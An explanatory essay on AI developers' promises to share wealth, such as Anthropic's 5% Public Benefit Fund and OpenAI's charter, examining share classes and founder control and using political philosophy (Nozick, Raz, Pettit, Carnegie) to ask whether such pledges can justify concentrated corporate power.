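# Promises to share AI wealth, and whether they can justify concentrated power

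## What AI companies have promised to share

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public benefit. Less than five weeks later, on November 19, its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under rules that give its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally.

The promise is a benefit-sharing pledge, a public promise by a company or its owners to pass part of the gains from AI to other people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made several such pledges since 2015. The sums can be very large. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's fund. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its public sale, they were worth about $70 billion. A reader can support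 giving $70 billion to good causes and still question whether the promise does anything to justify the power of the company behind it. Judging that requires knowing what AI developers expect to build and how company ownership works.

### Why a few developers might become very powerful

"Advanced AI" loosely refers to the most capable general-purpose systems, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can write, program, analyze and carry out long tasks for users. Developers often speak of a further goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition, one of several, depends on how well a system does paid work compared with people, regardless of what its mind is like.

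Such a system would change who receives income. An employer who now pays wages to an accountant could instead pay a smaller fee to the owner of an AI system. If this happened in most occupations, much of what the world now pays for labor could go to the owners of AI. But if many firms sold equally good systems, competition would push the fees down and customers would keep most of the gain. The worry about concentrated wealth therefore depends on there being few developers, or one with a long lead.

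Cost is one reason to expect few newcomers. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to its final prospectus (the document that describes a share sale to investors), cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Its public offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs, enough to cover the coming year's commitments and a small part of the rest. A newcomer would have to persuade investors to cover the same kind of gap between commitments and revenue.

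Investors have been willing to fund AI companies because they expect enormous profits. Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That valuation is based on expected future earnings and could fall. When OpenAI (2019) announced a new structure, it had around 100 employees but already expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

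Money on this scale can buy political influence through lobbying and donations. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for either, but this limit does not apply to the company itself. AI developers also make decisions that affect the public, such as whether to release a model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final judgment that a model is safe enough to release, although a safety committee of its nonprofit can halt the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about Anthropic, had seen no explicit rule in its prospectus sending such decisions to the board. People with no vote in either company bear much of the risk when these judgments go wrong.

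### Shares, votes and public purposes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a claim on the money the company makes and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day and approves the largest decisions. Proceeds are the money ownership yields, such as profits, dividends and gains in share value. Control is the ability to decide what a company does, through votes, board seats, vetoes or law.

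In the simplest company, someone who owns 5% of the shares receives 5% of the dividends and casts 5% of the votes. A company can separate proceeds from control by issuing several classes of shares with different rights. This practice predates AI developers. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg quotes.

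Anthropic took the separation unusually far. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that a company makes with the US securities regulator before a public share sale, lists five classes:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each and a full claim on proceeds.
- Class N shares have the same claim on proceeds but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold shares of this class, and so does the Public Benefit Fund.
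- The single Class F share belongs to a company that the seven founders own. It has no claim on proceeds and 50.1% of the general vote.
- The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It has no claim on proceeds either, but with it the trustees elect a majority of the board.
- Class E shares, for employees other than the founders, have votes on a few limited matters and no claim on proceeds.

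The founders' 50.1% does not give them full control, because the trustees choose four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker explains. The founders' share decides the other three. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those seats, however many Class A shares they buy. Their votes matter only when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case, Lichtenberg notes, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.

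The founders' share of the proceeds is much smaller than their share of the vote. They hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, which is about 10% of the company if the fund's 846.8 million shares are 5%. According to Sataua, a founder keeps a say over the special share by retaining just 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the public offering. All seven founders could give 98% of their stock to charity and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

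Some AI developers include a nonprofit in their corporate structure. A nonprofit has no owners who can take its surplus, and it must spend what it has on its stated purpose. It can still own part or all of an ordinary company, collect dividends like any other shareholder, and appoint directors if the company's charter provides for it. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft's stake after the same 2025 restructuring was about 27%, which gave it a slightly larger claim on proceeds but no such authority.

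Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. This legal status does not oblige a company to give anything away. Shareholders still own the profits, and the directors decide how to balance the competing interests.

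Legal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but employees who could leave and investors who could withhold money had enough power to reverse the decision.

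### The promises so far

OpenAI began to talk about sharing before it had any wealth. Its founding announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), described it as a nonprofit research company that aimed to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter stated this aim as a principle and named no amount. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it adopted a structure that let it take on investors. The promises made from that year onward are more concrete, and variously offer profits above a limit, shares or cryptocurrency.

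| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI begins as a nonprofit with the aim of benefiting humanity as a whole |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter, with a commitment to broadly distributed benefits |
| March 2019 | OpenAI adopts a profit cap, a limit on an investor's total return above which the money goes to its nonprofit |
| 2020 | Researchers publish the Windfall Clause report, which proposes that AI firms bind themselves to donate a rising share of extremely large profits |
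| July 2023 | Worldcoin, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, launches and offers cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its recapitalization, replacing the capped-profit structure with ordinary shares in a PBC |
| July 2026 | News outlets report that OpenAI has offered equity to the US government |
| October 2026 | Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund |
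| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq |

Anthropic's founders have also each promised 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes, although the company describes those pledges in a filing as voluntary and revocable. Anthropic says the new fund, the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' donations together come to roughly 20% of its shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund makes up about a quarter of that total. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their pledges would add about eight percentage points, and the employee program presumably accounts for the rest.

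Executives mostly give economic reasons for sharing. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the companies call sharing imperative because AI could disrupt work and livelihoods. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) likewise says that AI may create great wealth while making many workers' lives unstable, and that the fund might respond with large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 of a "wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people made rich by AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects.

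Companies also have self-interested reasons to make these promises. A company about to sell shares benefits from public goodwill, and *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) places the pledge in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI. The timing suggests such a motive but cannot explain every promise, since OpenAI committed itself to broad benefit in 2015, when it had no product and no shares to sell.

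### Giving as an offset for power

Suppose a mining company dominates a town, and residents have no say over where it digs or what it releases into the river. The company builds them a hospital, and someone cites the hospital to defend the company's power. That person is treating the hospital as a legitimacy offset, which is a benefit offered or counted as making up for power that has no other justification. Power is legitimate when it is rightfully held.

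Carbon offsets follow a similar pattern, in which an airline keeps burning fuel and pays someone to plant trees. The effects of both can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed rate at which a hospital makes up for having no say over the river. Anthropic's 5% and 50.1% also lack a common unit, although both are percentages, because one is a share of the stock and the other a share of the votes.

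The term is mostly a label that analysts apply, since companies seldom claim that giving entitles them to power. Anthropic presents its fund as another way to pursue its mission, and it separately defends the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a way to hold the company to its public purpose. Amodei's argument is about what the newly rich owe others, and a person can accept all of it and still think they should have less say over AI.

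OpenAI's charter comes closest to linking shared wealth with concentrated power. In its section on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits in a single sentence to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The charter words these as separate obligations, so OpenAI could distribute a great deal of money and still break its promise by helping to concentrate power.

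A pledge can still work as an offset even if nobody proposed it as one. A legislator deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers may go easier on a company that has promised billions to the public, and voters may mind its power less. The pledge has then raised the company's perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that its power is rightful. Opinion polls can measure that belief, but whether it is correct depends on what makes power rightful.

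## Deciding what a promise must do to justify power

In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) reduce the subject to the question of why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Philosophers have mostly asked this about governments, but an AI developer can also exercise power, even without police or laws. It can decide which models the world gets and what safeguards they have, and people who never bought anything from it have to live with the results.

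The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which means people believe that power is legitimate, from normative legitimacy, which requires power to meet some moral standard whatever people believe. The two can differ. A company can be popular because it has hidden the harm it does, and protecting a hated minority can make a court unpopular.

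Belief alone cannot define legitimacy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pointed out that such definitions tend to be circular. If a legitimate government is one whose subjects view it as legitimate, we still have to explain what those subjects believe about it, and the explanation brings back the idea of rightful power.

### Justifying power by its results

Some theories allow good results to justify power. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of argument for a government's right to rule. Input-oriented arguments appeal to what the governed want, and output-oriented arguments appeal to what is good for them. Lincoln's "government by the people" expresses the first kind and "government for the people" the second. A benefit-sharing pledge looks like an output-oriented argument, because whoever makes it offers people something good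 without asking for their votes.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks. An output argument concerns how well the powerful do the specific job they have power over. If the mining company in the earlier example kept the river cleaner than a town council would, it would have an output argument for managing the river. The hospital isn't evidence of how well the company manages the river. Similarly, Anthropic or OpenAI could defend its control over releases by showing that it has judged the dangers well, but a $70 billion fund isn't evidence of whether it has.

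Sharing does directly answer one complaint, that AI will move income from workers to a few owners, because it passes some of that income back. A large enough pledge could in principle settle this complaint about wealth, but it would not resolve the complaint about decisions.

Democracies also have courts, elections and a free press, which keep officials working for the public after the first good results. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third category, "throughput", for the quality of the process between the public's input and the results: accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. If a generous company lacks these, little prevents it from becoming less generous later.

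In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed another results-based test, the service conception of authority. Raz held that authorities exist to serve the people they direct, and that an authority is normally legitimate if those people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions than by working things out for themselves. For example, a patient who wants to recover does better by following a pharmacist's dosage instructions than by guessing. Raz later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which would rule out giving an expert authority over whom people marry.

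Under Raz's test, someone can have authority on one subject but not another. A developer with unusual expertise might deserve deference on how to contain a dangerous model but not on tax policy. The amount the developer gives away does not affect the result, because putting money in a charitable fund does not make its safety advice more accurate.

### Nozick's case for power with compensation

Nozick came closer than either of them to making a payment the condition of rightful power. A libertarian, he held that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, limited to protecting life, liberty, property and contract. Anarchists objected that even this state violates rights, because it stops people from enforcing justice for themselves. According to Eric Mack, Nozick encountered this objection in a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard in the late 1960s. Nozick's reply takes up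 the first part of his book.

Nozick's argument starts with people who have rights but no government. They pay private agencies to protect them, and in each territory one agency, or a federation of them, comes to dominate. A few "independents" refuse to sign up and punish wrongdoers by their own methods, some of which are unreliable. An independent who consults tea leaves, to use Nozick's example, may well punish an innocent client of the agency.

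On this account, everyone has the right to resist a method of punishment that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair. Clients transfer this right to their agency, which has only the rights its clients gave it, however large it is. But because it is the strongest party, it alone can enforce its own judgment of which methods are acceptable. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly, meaning one that comes from strength rather than a special grant of permission.

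The agency forbids the independents to punish its clients. Some independents might never have harmed an innocent person, and the ban leaves them unable to deter anyone who wrongs them. Nozick compares them with an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The epileptic might have driven safely all his life, yet he bears the whole burden of making others safer. Nozick therefore adopts a principle of compensation, under which people who make themselves safer by forbidding an action that only might cause harm must make up for the disadvantage they impose.

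Nozick argues that an agency can have a conditional right to forbid an action, provided it compensates the people it restricts. He is answering the objection that an agency with a right to forbid the action owes nothing, while an agency without that right should stop forbidding it. On his view, compensation is part of what makes the ban permissible, so an agency that doesn't provide it does wrong.

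The principle also determines the size of the payment. Suppose the epileptic would need $6,000 a year for taxis and would have spent $4,000 a year running a car. The people who keep him off the road owe him the $2,000 difference. Nozick thinks the cheapest way to compensate the independents is usually for the agency to protect them against its own clients, at a reduced price if they cannot afford the full one. Once it does so, it protects everyone in the territory and has become a minimal state.

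Even then, the dominant agency has no right to be dominant, though it is entitled to use the powers its clients gave it. Nozick compares it with a restaurant. A diner who walks in entitles the restaurant to serve and bill him, but no restaurant, however good, is entitled to be chosen.

Rothbard rejects this argument in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that is also online at Mises Daily. He objects that real states did not arise in the peaceful way Nozick describes, and that a single committed anarchist whom no sum could compensate would make the scheme fail. The second objection is harsh, since Nozick requires compensation only for disadvantages, not for all distress. The historical objection matters more for companies, because an argument that depends on a clean history can defend only the firms that have one.

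### What Nozick's argument would require of an AI developer

Suppose a leading developer persuades a government to ban others from training powerful models on the grounds that their methods are unsafe. This resembles the agency's ban on tea leaves. Under the principle of compensation, those who gain safety from the ban would owe something to those it disadvantages, such as university researchers who can no longer do their work. The natural payment would again be in kind, perhaps access to the developer's own models. A rival with other profitable lines of business would get nothing, because Nozick doesn't count losing one's most lucrative option as a disadvantage. Because the ban makes the general public safer, they would be among those who owe, and a charitable fund for the world at large would pay the wrong people.

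More often, the complaint is that the developer itself puts others at risk. Nozick treats such cases separately and more strictly. He defines full compensation as the amount that leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. Say a company wants to do something that affects you, you would accept no less than $100 for allowing it, and the company would pay up to $1,000. Full compensation gives you about $100 and leaves the company about $900 better off. Nozick thinks this divides the benefits of the exchange unfairly. Market compensation is the price you and the company would have agreed on if you had bargained beforehand. It will usually be higher than full compensation, and the only accurate way to discover it is to negotiate. By this standard, a developer could not set a fair percentage on its own.

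Some acts should remain forbidden even if the person who does them pays in full. Someone who hears that a neighbor collected $2,000 for a broken arm might think the neighbor was lucky. If a stranger then said, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," the same person would spend the month in dread. Compensating the eventual victims does nothing for everyone else who was afraid. Nozick also allows that some injuries may have no adequate compensation at all, and that nobody can be sure in advance that they will have enough money to pay. These objections apply with some force to a company whose own staff think its product could cause a catastrophe.

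Nozick would not necessarily forbid AI development. He admits that his tradition has no principled way to say how small a risk must be before imposing it stops violating rights, and he thinks it absurd to ban every risky act. He would also resist stopping a company merely from growing strong. He argues that a country may strike first at an enemy who has started the countdown on a weapon, but may not attack a neighbor for arming if the neighbor has not yet decided to do wrong. On this view, a developer that became dominant by selling good products to willing customers has so far done nothing that it must offset.

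Nozick's view of corporate liability is less favorable to developers. Customers, creditors and workers may agree by contract to limit what a company owes them. But a company's liability to people "involuntarily intertwined with it" would have no limit, and he expects the company to buy insurance. A developer that followed this view would first use its money to cover the harm it might do to bystanders.

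On this argument, a pledge to share wealth does very little to offset concentrated power. Developers owe nothing for their size alone, but they owe anyone they wrong an amount that depends on the loss. Nozick concedes that the operators of his agency might not pay what they owe. He assumes that people generally do what morality requires, but says he would feel more confident if they also had some other incentive.

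### The rich as trustees

In his June 1889 essay *Wealth*, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie made the best-known argument that large fortunes are justified because their owners will give them away. He said the problem of the age was the proper administration of wealth, so that rich and poor could live in harmony. He wanted the law to leave people free to accumulate. In return, he thought, the rich man should live modestly, provide for his dependents and treat the rest of his income as trust funds, acting as agent for his poorer neighbors and "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves".

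Carnegie held that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", a rule that requires giving away much more than 5% of a company's shares. The rule rests on the practical claim that a large sum in capable hands can build things that the same sum would not if it reached the public a few dollars at a time, and there is some truth in this.

But Carnegie's "trustee" is not bound the way a legal trustee is. A legal trustee manages property for others under terms that a court will enforce, and can lose the position for breaking them. Carnegie's rich man appoints himself, chooses the purposes and judges whether he has met them. The argument depends on his superior ability, and the only evidence for that ability is that he became rich. In 1892 Carnegie's company broke a strike at its steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. Six years later he opened a fine library for the district, but the steelworkers had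 no more say over their hours than before.

Two political theorists have argued that such giving can make the original problem worse. Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), describes big philanthropy as an exercise of power in which donors direct private wealth toward public purposes, answer to no voters and, in the United States, receive tax breaks. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), objects even to some gifts that do good, because they let donors steer matters that citizens should decide together, or treat recipients as poor judges of their own interests. If they are right, a developer that funds the nonprofits, universities and local services around it gains a second kind of power in addition to the one its giving was supposed to make up for.

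Neither Reich nor Saunders-Hastings wants to abolish philanthropy. Reich defends foundations that try long-term experiments that politicians facing elections and companies facing markets would avoid. Donors can meet much of Saunders-Hastings's objection by letting others choose what to fund. The objection seems a good reason to scrutinize who controls a fund, but not to refuse the money, since the people who would go without it seldom have power.

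### Consent and the kindly master

Consent theories hold that power over adults is rightful only if they have agreed to it. John Locke thought that nobody may force another person into political society, even if most people choose to enter. Defenders of existing power have often replied that people who enjoy its benefits have in effect accepted it.

The most careful version of that reply is the principle of fairness, which H. L. A. Hart proposed and John Rawls took up. It holds that when people restrain themselves under common rules for everyone's advantage, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Nozick objects with the example of a neighborhood whose residents find a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to entertain the rest. After 138 days of enjoying other people's music and jokes, your turn comes. Nozick says you owe them nothing, because you never agreed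 and might have preferred no broadcasts at all. Similarly, he says, someone may not throw books into your house and then demand payment.

Many philosophers think Nozick is too quick here, because his examples involve trivial benefits and a legal system is not a trivial benefit. Their dispute hardly matters for a corporate pledge, because Hart's principle covers joint ventures in which everyone accepts limits, and a company that gives away shares while keeping its votes has not entered one with the public. Democratic theories require that people have an equal say over decisions that bind them all, and a payment gives them no say unless its terms provide one.

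Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination explains why good treatment might not be enough. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to the Romans, who thought that a free person was one without a master. Their example was a slave whose kind master seldom or never interferes with him. Even without interference, the slave is unfree because he can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) identifies this dependence on another's will as what the Romans meant by *dominatio*.

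More kindness from the master will not free the slave, because the master can withdraw it. Only an outside check can free the slave, such as a law the master cannot set aside or a court the slave can use. A pledge that a company may revoke is like the master's kindness. A binding pledge is better because it takes away the company's choice to keep the money, but the company still makes its other choices, including what to build and when to release it.

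Critics have two good replies. The first is that if the ability to interfere counts as domination, then domination is everywhere, in any workplace and between any two neighbors of unequal strength. Republicans, as followers of this tradition call themselves, disagree about how to narrow the idea, and some confine it to power that institutions create or support. The second is that an outside check may only give the slave a new master, because a public strong enough to restrain the old master is also strong enough to interfere with the slave. Pettit answers that citizens can share control of the state on equal terms. This seems right as an ideal, but it describes few actual states very well.

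Money can also reduce dependence. A worker with savings can leave a bad employer, and an unconditional payment may make people more independent of those who would control them. Pettit has defended a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on these grounds. But such a payment does not help its recipients stop the release of a dangerous model.

### How much power is too much?

The best general reply to the democratic objections is probably that AI developers are private firms whose customers have chosen them, and private firms do not usually have to earn the right to make decisions about their own products. A bakery, for example, needs no democratic mandate, and few people think its power requires a justification beyond fair dealing.

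The reply works for the bakery because its customers can go elsewhere, the law can deal with spoiled food, and people who never eat there have little to fear from it. Each of these conditions can be a matter of degree. An AI company with several close competitors and an effective regulator is more like the bakery than a state, but one with a long lead, whose mistakes could injure millions of people who never used its product, is not. Scharpf treats legitimacy as relational, meaning that it depends on who is asking whom to accept what, and this fits companies as well as governments. A company needs more justification the more it can impose on people who have no way out.

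No one has a precise threshold, and the example of electricity companies suggests that there may be no need for one. They have a great deal of power over their customers, and most countries regulate them closely rather than elect their managers. Strong law might make a powerful AI developer legitimate in the same way. But then the developer's power would be legitimate because of the law, even if the company kept all its profits. A pledge may answer complaints about money, but otherwise it seems unnecessary where power is modest and the wrong remedy where power is great.

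### Testing the comparison with carbon offsets

Carbon offsets show what an offset needs in order to work. They can work because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in one place causes the same warming as a tonne emitted in another. Careful buyers then ask whether the reduction would have happened without their money, whether it will last, and whether it has been verified.

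Additionality is a test of whether the payment changed anything. If the owner was never going to cut down the forest, paying to preserve it saves no carbon. A benefit-sharing pledge fails the same test if the company would have given the money anyway, or if it makes the pledge to head off a tax that would have raised as much.

Permanence means that the benefit lasts as long as the harm. A forest fire can release in a week the carbon that the trees took decades to absorb. Similarly, Anthropic's founders can revoke their 80% pledges, and a later board or a new corporate structure can undo commitments that looked settled. The power a company gained in the meantime may be hard to take back.

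Verification requires someone other than whoever made the promise to measure the result. Even the size of a stock pledge is uncertain, because if Anthropic's share price fell by half, so would the value of its fund. Outsiders need to see how many shares a fund holds, when it sells them and who receives the money.

A pledge could pass all of these tests and still not offset the wrong, because payment cannot cancel some wrongs. Money can replace lost wages. Nozick suggests that airlines could pay to soundproof houses near an airport and then compensate for any remaining loss in the houses' value, which comes close to undoing the harm. But when a company takes away people's say over a risk to their lives, paying them does not restore that say. Payment replaces exactly what was lost only when the complaint is about income, and even then the money has to reach the people who lost it.

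### Questions to ask about a pledge

A pledge can be an excellent gift without justifying anyone's power, so its value as a gift is worth judging separately from its value as a justification. The following questions help with both.

- What is shared? A share of the proceeds answers complaints about wealth. Complaints about decisions call for a share of control, or a law that limits what the company may decide.
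- How much? The useful comparison is with the losses that people suffer and the gains that the company makes from exposing them to risk. A large dollar figure can be small beside either.
- Does it bind? Someone outside the company should be able to enforce the promise, or it remains a kindness.
- Does it last? A merger, a change of leaders or a new legal structure may alter the terms just as the money becomes large.
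- Will it arrive? Between the announcement and the recipient come share prices, costs, delays and the practical problem of finding the people who should be paid.
- Who decides? If the donor chooses the recipients and purposes, the gift may enlarge the donor's power.
- Is it additional? The baseline is what the public would have received without the pledge, including through taxes, public ownership and gifts that the donors already intended to make.

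## Separating a share of the money from a share of control

A developer that promises to share the benefits of AI might mean free software, a yearly payment, some of its stock or a seat on its board. These differ in what recipients can do when the company makes a decision that harms them.

A pledge of income gives recipients only money. Under the Windfall Clause, for example, firms would donate a rising share of their profits once those profits became enormous. Recipients would have no claim on the firm itself, and in a year without a windfall they would receive nothing.

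Nonvoting shares go further, because the holder owns part of the company. Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares gain value if the company does, and a holder can sell them even in a year when the company makes a loss.

Free access to AI systems is a gift in kind. Anthropic lets 10,000 scientists start using Claude at no cost, with free standard seats for their research teams for up to a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits to each of at least 400 organizations that host members of its Claude Corps. A laboratory that could not afford a subscription may value free access more than a small check. But the company still chooses the model, the rules of use and the price after the free period ends.

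A pledge can also transfer control, through votes, board seats or vetoes. Anthropic's single Class T share, for example, pays nothing but lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the company's seven directors.

Contracts can also give control. Seven companies, including Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, bought Class N shares in the private sale alongside Anthropic's public offering, and five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner says these rights don't show that a supplier has ever put pressure on Anthropic. Still, a charity with the same shares would have no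 comparable contract.

A cap on an owner's profits may leave the owner's influence intact. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that profit caps are often ineffective when owners have strategic goals or can benefit indirectly. A chip maker might accept a poor return on its shares in an AI company if that company kept buying its chips.

### What Anthropic has put in its fund

Anthropic has set aside 5% of its stock in its Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), a type of private company whose owners largely write its internal rules.

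Suppose a brewery with 95 shares issues five more and keeps them. Nobody outside the brewery has gained anything yet, and the owners have lost nothing, because whatever the five shares earn goes back to the brewery. The gift happens when the brewery gives those shares away, or sells them and gives away the money. Each existing owner then has a smaller fraction of the business.

Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so its fund will have to do one or the other before it can pay anyone. The $70 billion is the value, at the offer price, of the stock that Anthropic has reserved for giving. How much reaches the public will depend on when the fund sells and at what price.

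The plan needed stockholders' approval, which Anthropic was still seeking when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared on October 21. Five days later, Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic had put the 846.8 million shares into the fund, which suggests that the stockholders had agreed. People who bought shares in November could consider the commitment when deciding what to pay.

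Nobody votes the fund's shares while the fund holds them, because they are nonvoting Class N shares. Delaware law also generally bars a company from voting its own stock, including stock it holds through a subsidiary. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated party, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). So if the fund sells its shares to pay displaced workers in cash, the voting rights go to the investors who buy the shares, not to the workers.

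If the fund instead gave all its shares to independent charities, those charities could have about 3.5% of the general vote. Amazon, Google and the fund together hold roughly a third of the company in Class N stock, so the fund's 5% would be about 7% of the Class A shares after conversion. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote.

Even those votes might not stay with the charities. The exhibits Rijo examined include two irrevocable proxies that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities. The charities cannot withdraw this permission, though they still receive whatever the shares earn. The proxies do not cover the fund, but they show that a charity can be given Anthropic stock without the right to vote it.

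An LLC's owner directs its spending by default, so Anthropic's board and managers would choose whom the fund pays unless the LLC's own rules provided otherwise. EconoTimes reported in October that the company had named no overseers, recipients or payment schedule, but planned to publish more about the fund's governance, along with a public benefit report, in the following months.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity so that it could shift between different forms of giving. This is a reasonable motive, because US charity law makes it hard for a foundation to give money to people who are not poor or otherwise in need, a group that may include laid-off programmers. But the law also requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its assets each year and file public accounts, while an LLC has no minimum payout and discloses less. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department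 at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess.

### Why the baseline matters

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. As of October, the company had not disclosed the baseline, and its announcement can be read in two ways.

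On the first reading, the company's value must grow by half from one step to the next, so the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline. On the second, every step equals half of the original baseline, so they come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times. The difference is slight at first but widens as the company grows. If its value grows tenfold, it passes five steps on the first reading, which add 10 percentage points to the initial 5%, and eighteen on the second, which add 36.

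| Value as a multiple of the baseline | Most the fund could hold if steps compound | Most it could hold if steps use the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
| 20 | 19% | 81% |

The second reading cannot be right without a cap, because at 25 times the baseline it would give the fund more than the whole company. Anthropic probably means compounding steps, in which case the fund would grow slowly even in a very large boom. If the company's value rose tenfold from $1.5 trillion at the public offering to $15 trillion, the difference between a 15% share and a 41% share would be $3.9 trillion.

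The timing also depends on which valuation is the baseline. If it is the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, the public offering already passed the first step, and the board could add 2% now, worth $30 billion at the offer price. If it is the offering's own valuation, the board would have to wait until the company is worth $2.25 trillion.

A company's value can also rise without making its owners any richer. If investors put $500 billion of new cash into a company worth $1 trillion, it is worth $1.5 trillion afterward, but each existing share is worth the same as before. This would count as a 50% rise under a rule based on total value, but not under one based on share price. The board also has discretion over every step, so the company could pass all of them without the board adding anything, which makes the first 5% the only firm number in the promise.

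### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's 20% total includes giving from the fund, the founders and the employee program, in which about half the staff take part, according to ABC News. None of this giving reduces the founders' votes. A founder who gave away the promised 80% would still have ten times the stock needed to keep a say over the Class F share.

The Founder LLC, which holds this share, keeps 50.1% of the general vote however much new stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. In its filing, Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). This argument is about how well they will use power, so it does not depend on how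 much they give away.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust does take some control away from them, though one of its four board seats requires additional approval. The trust gained its majority gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which special shares let the trust elect more directors over time. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; the head of a national security think tank; and a Harvard physicist. A fifth trustee seat is empty.

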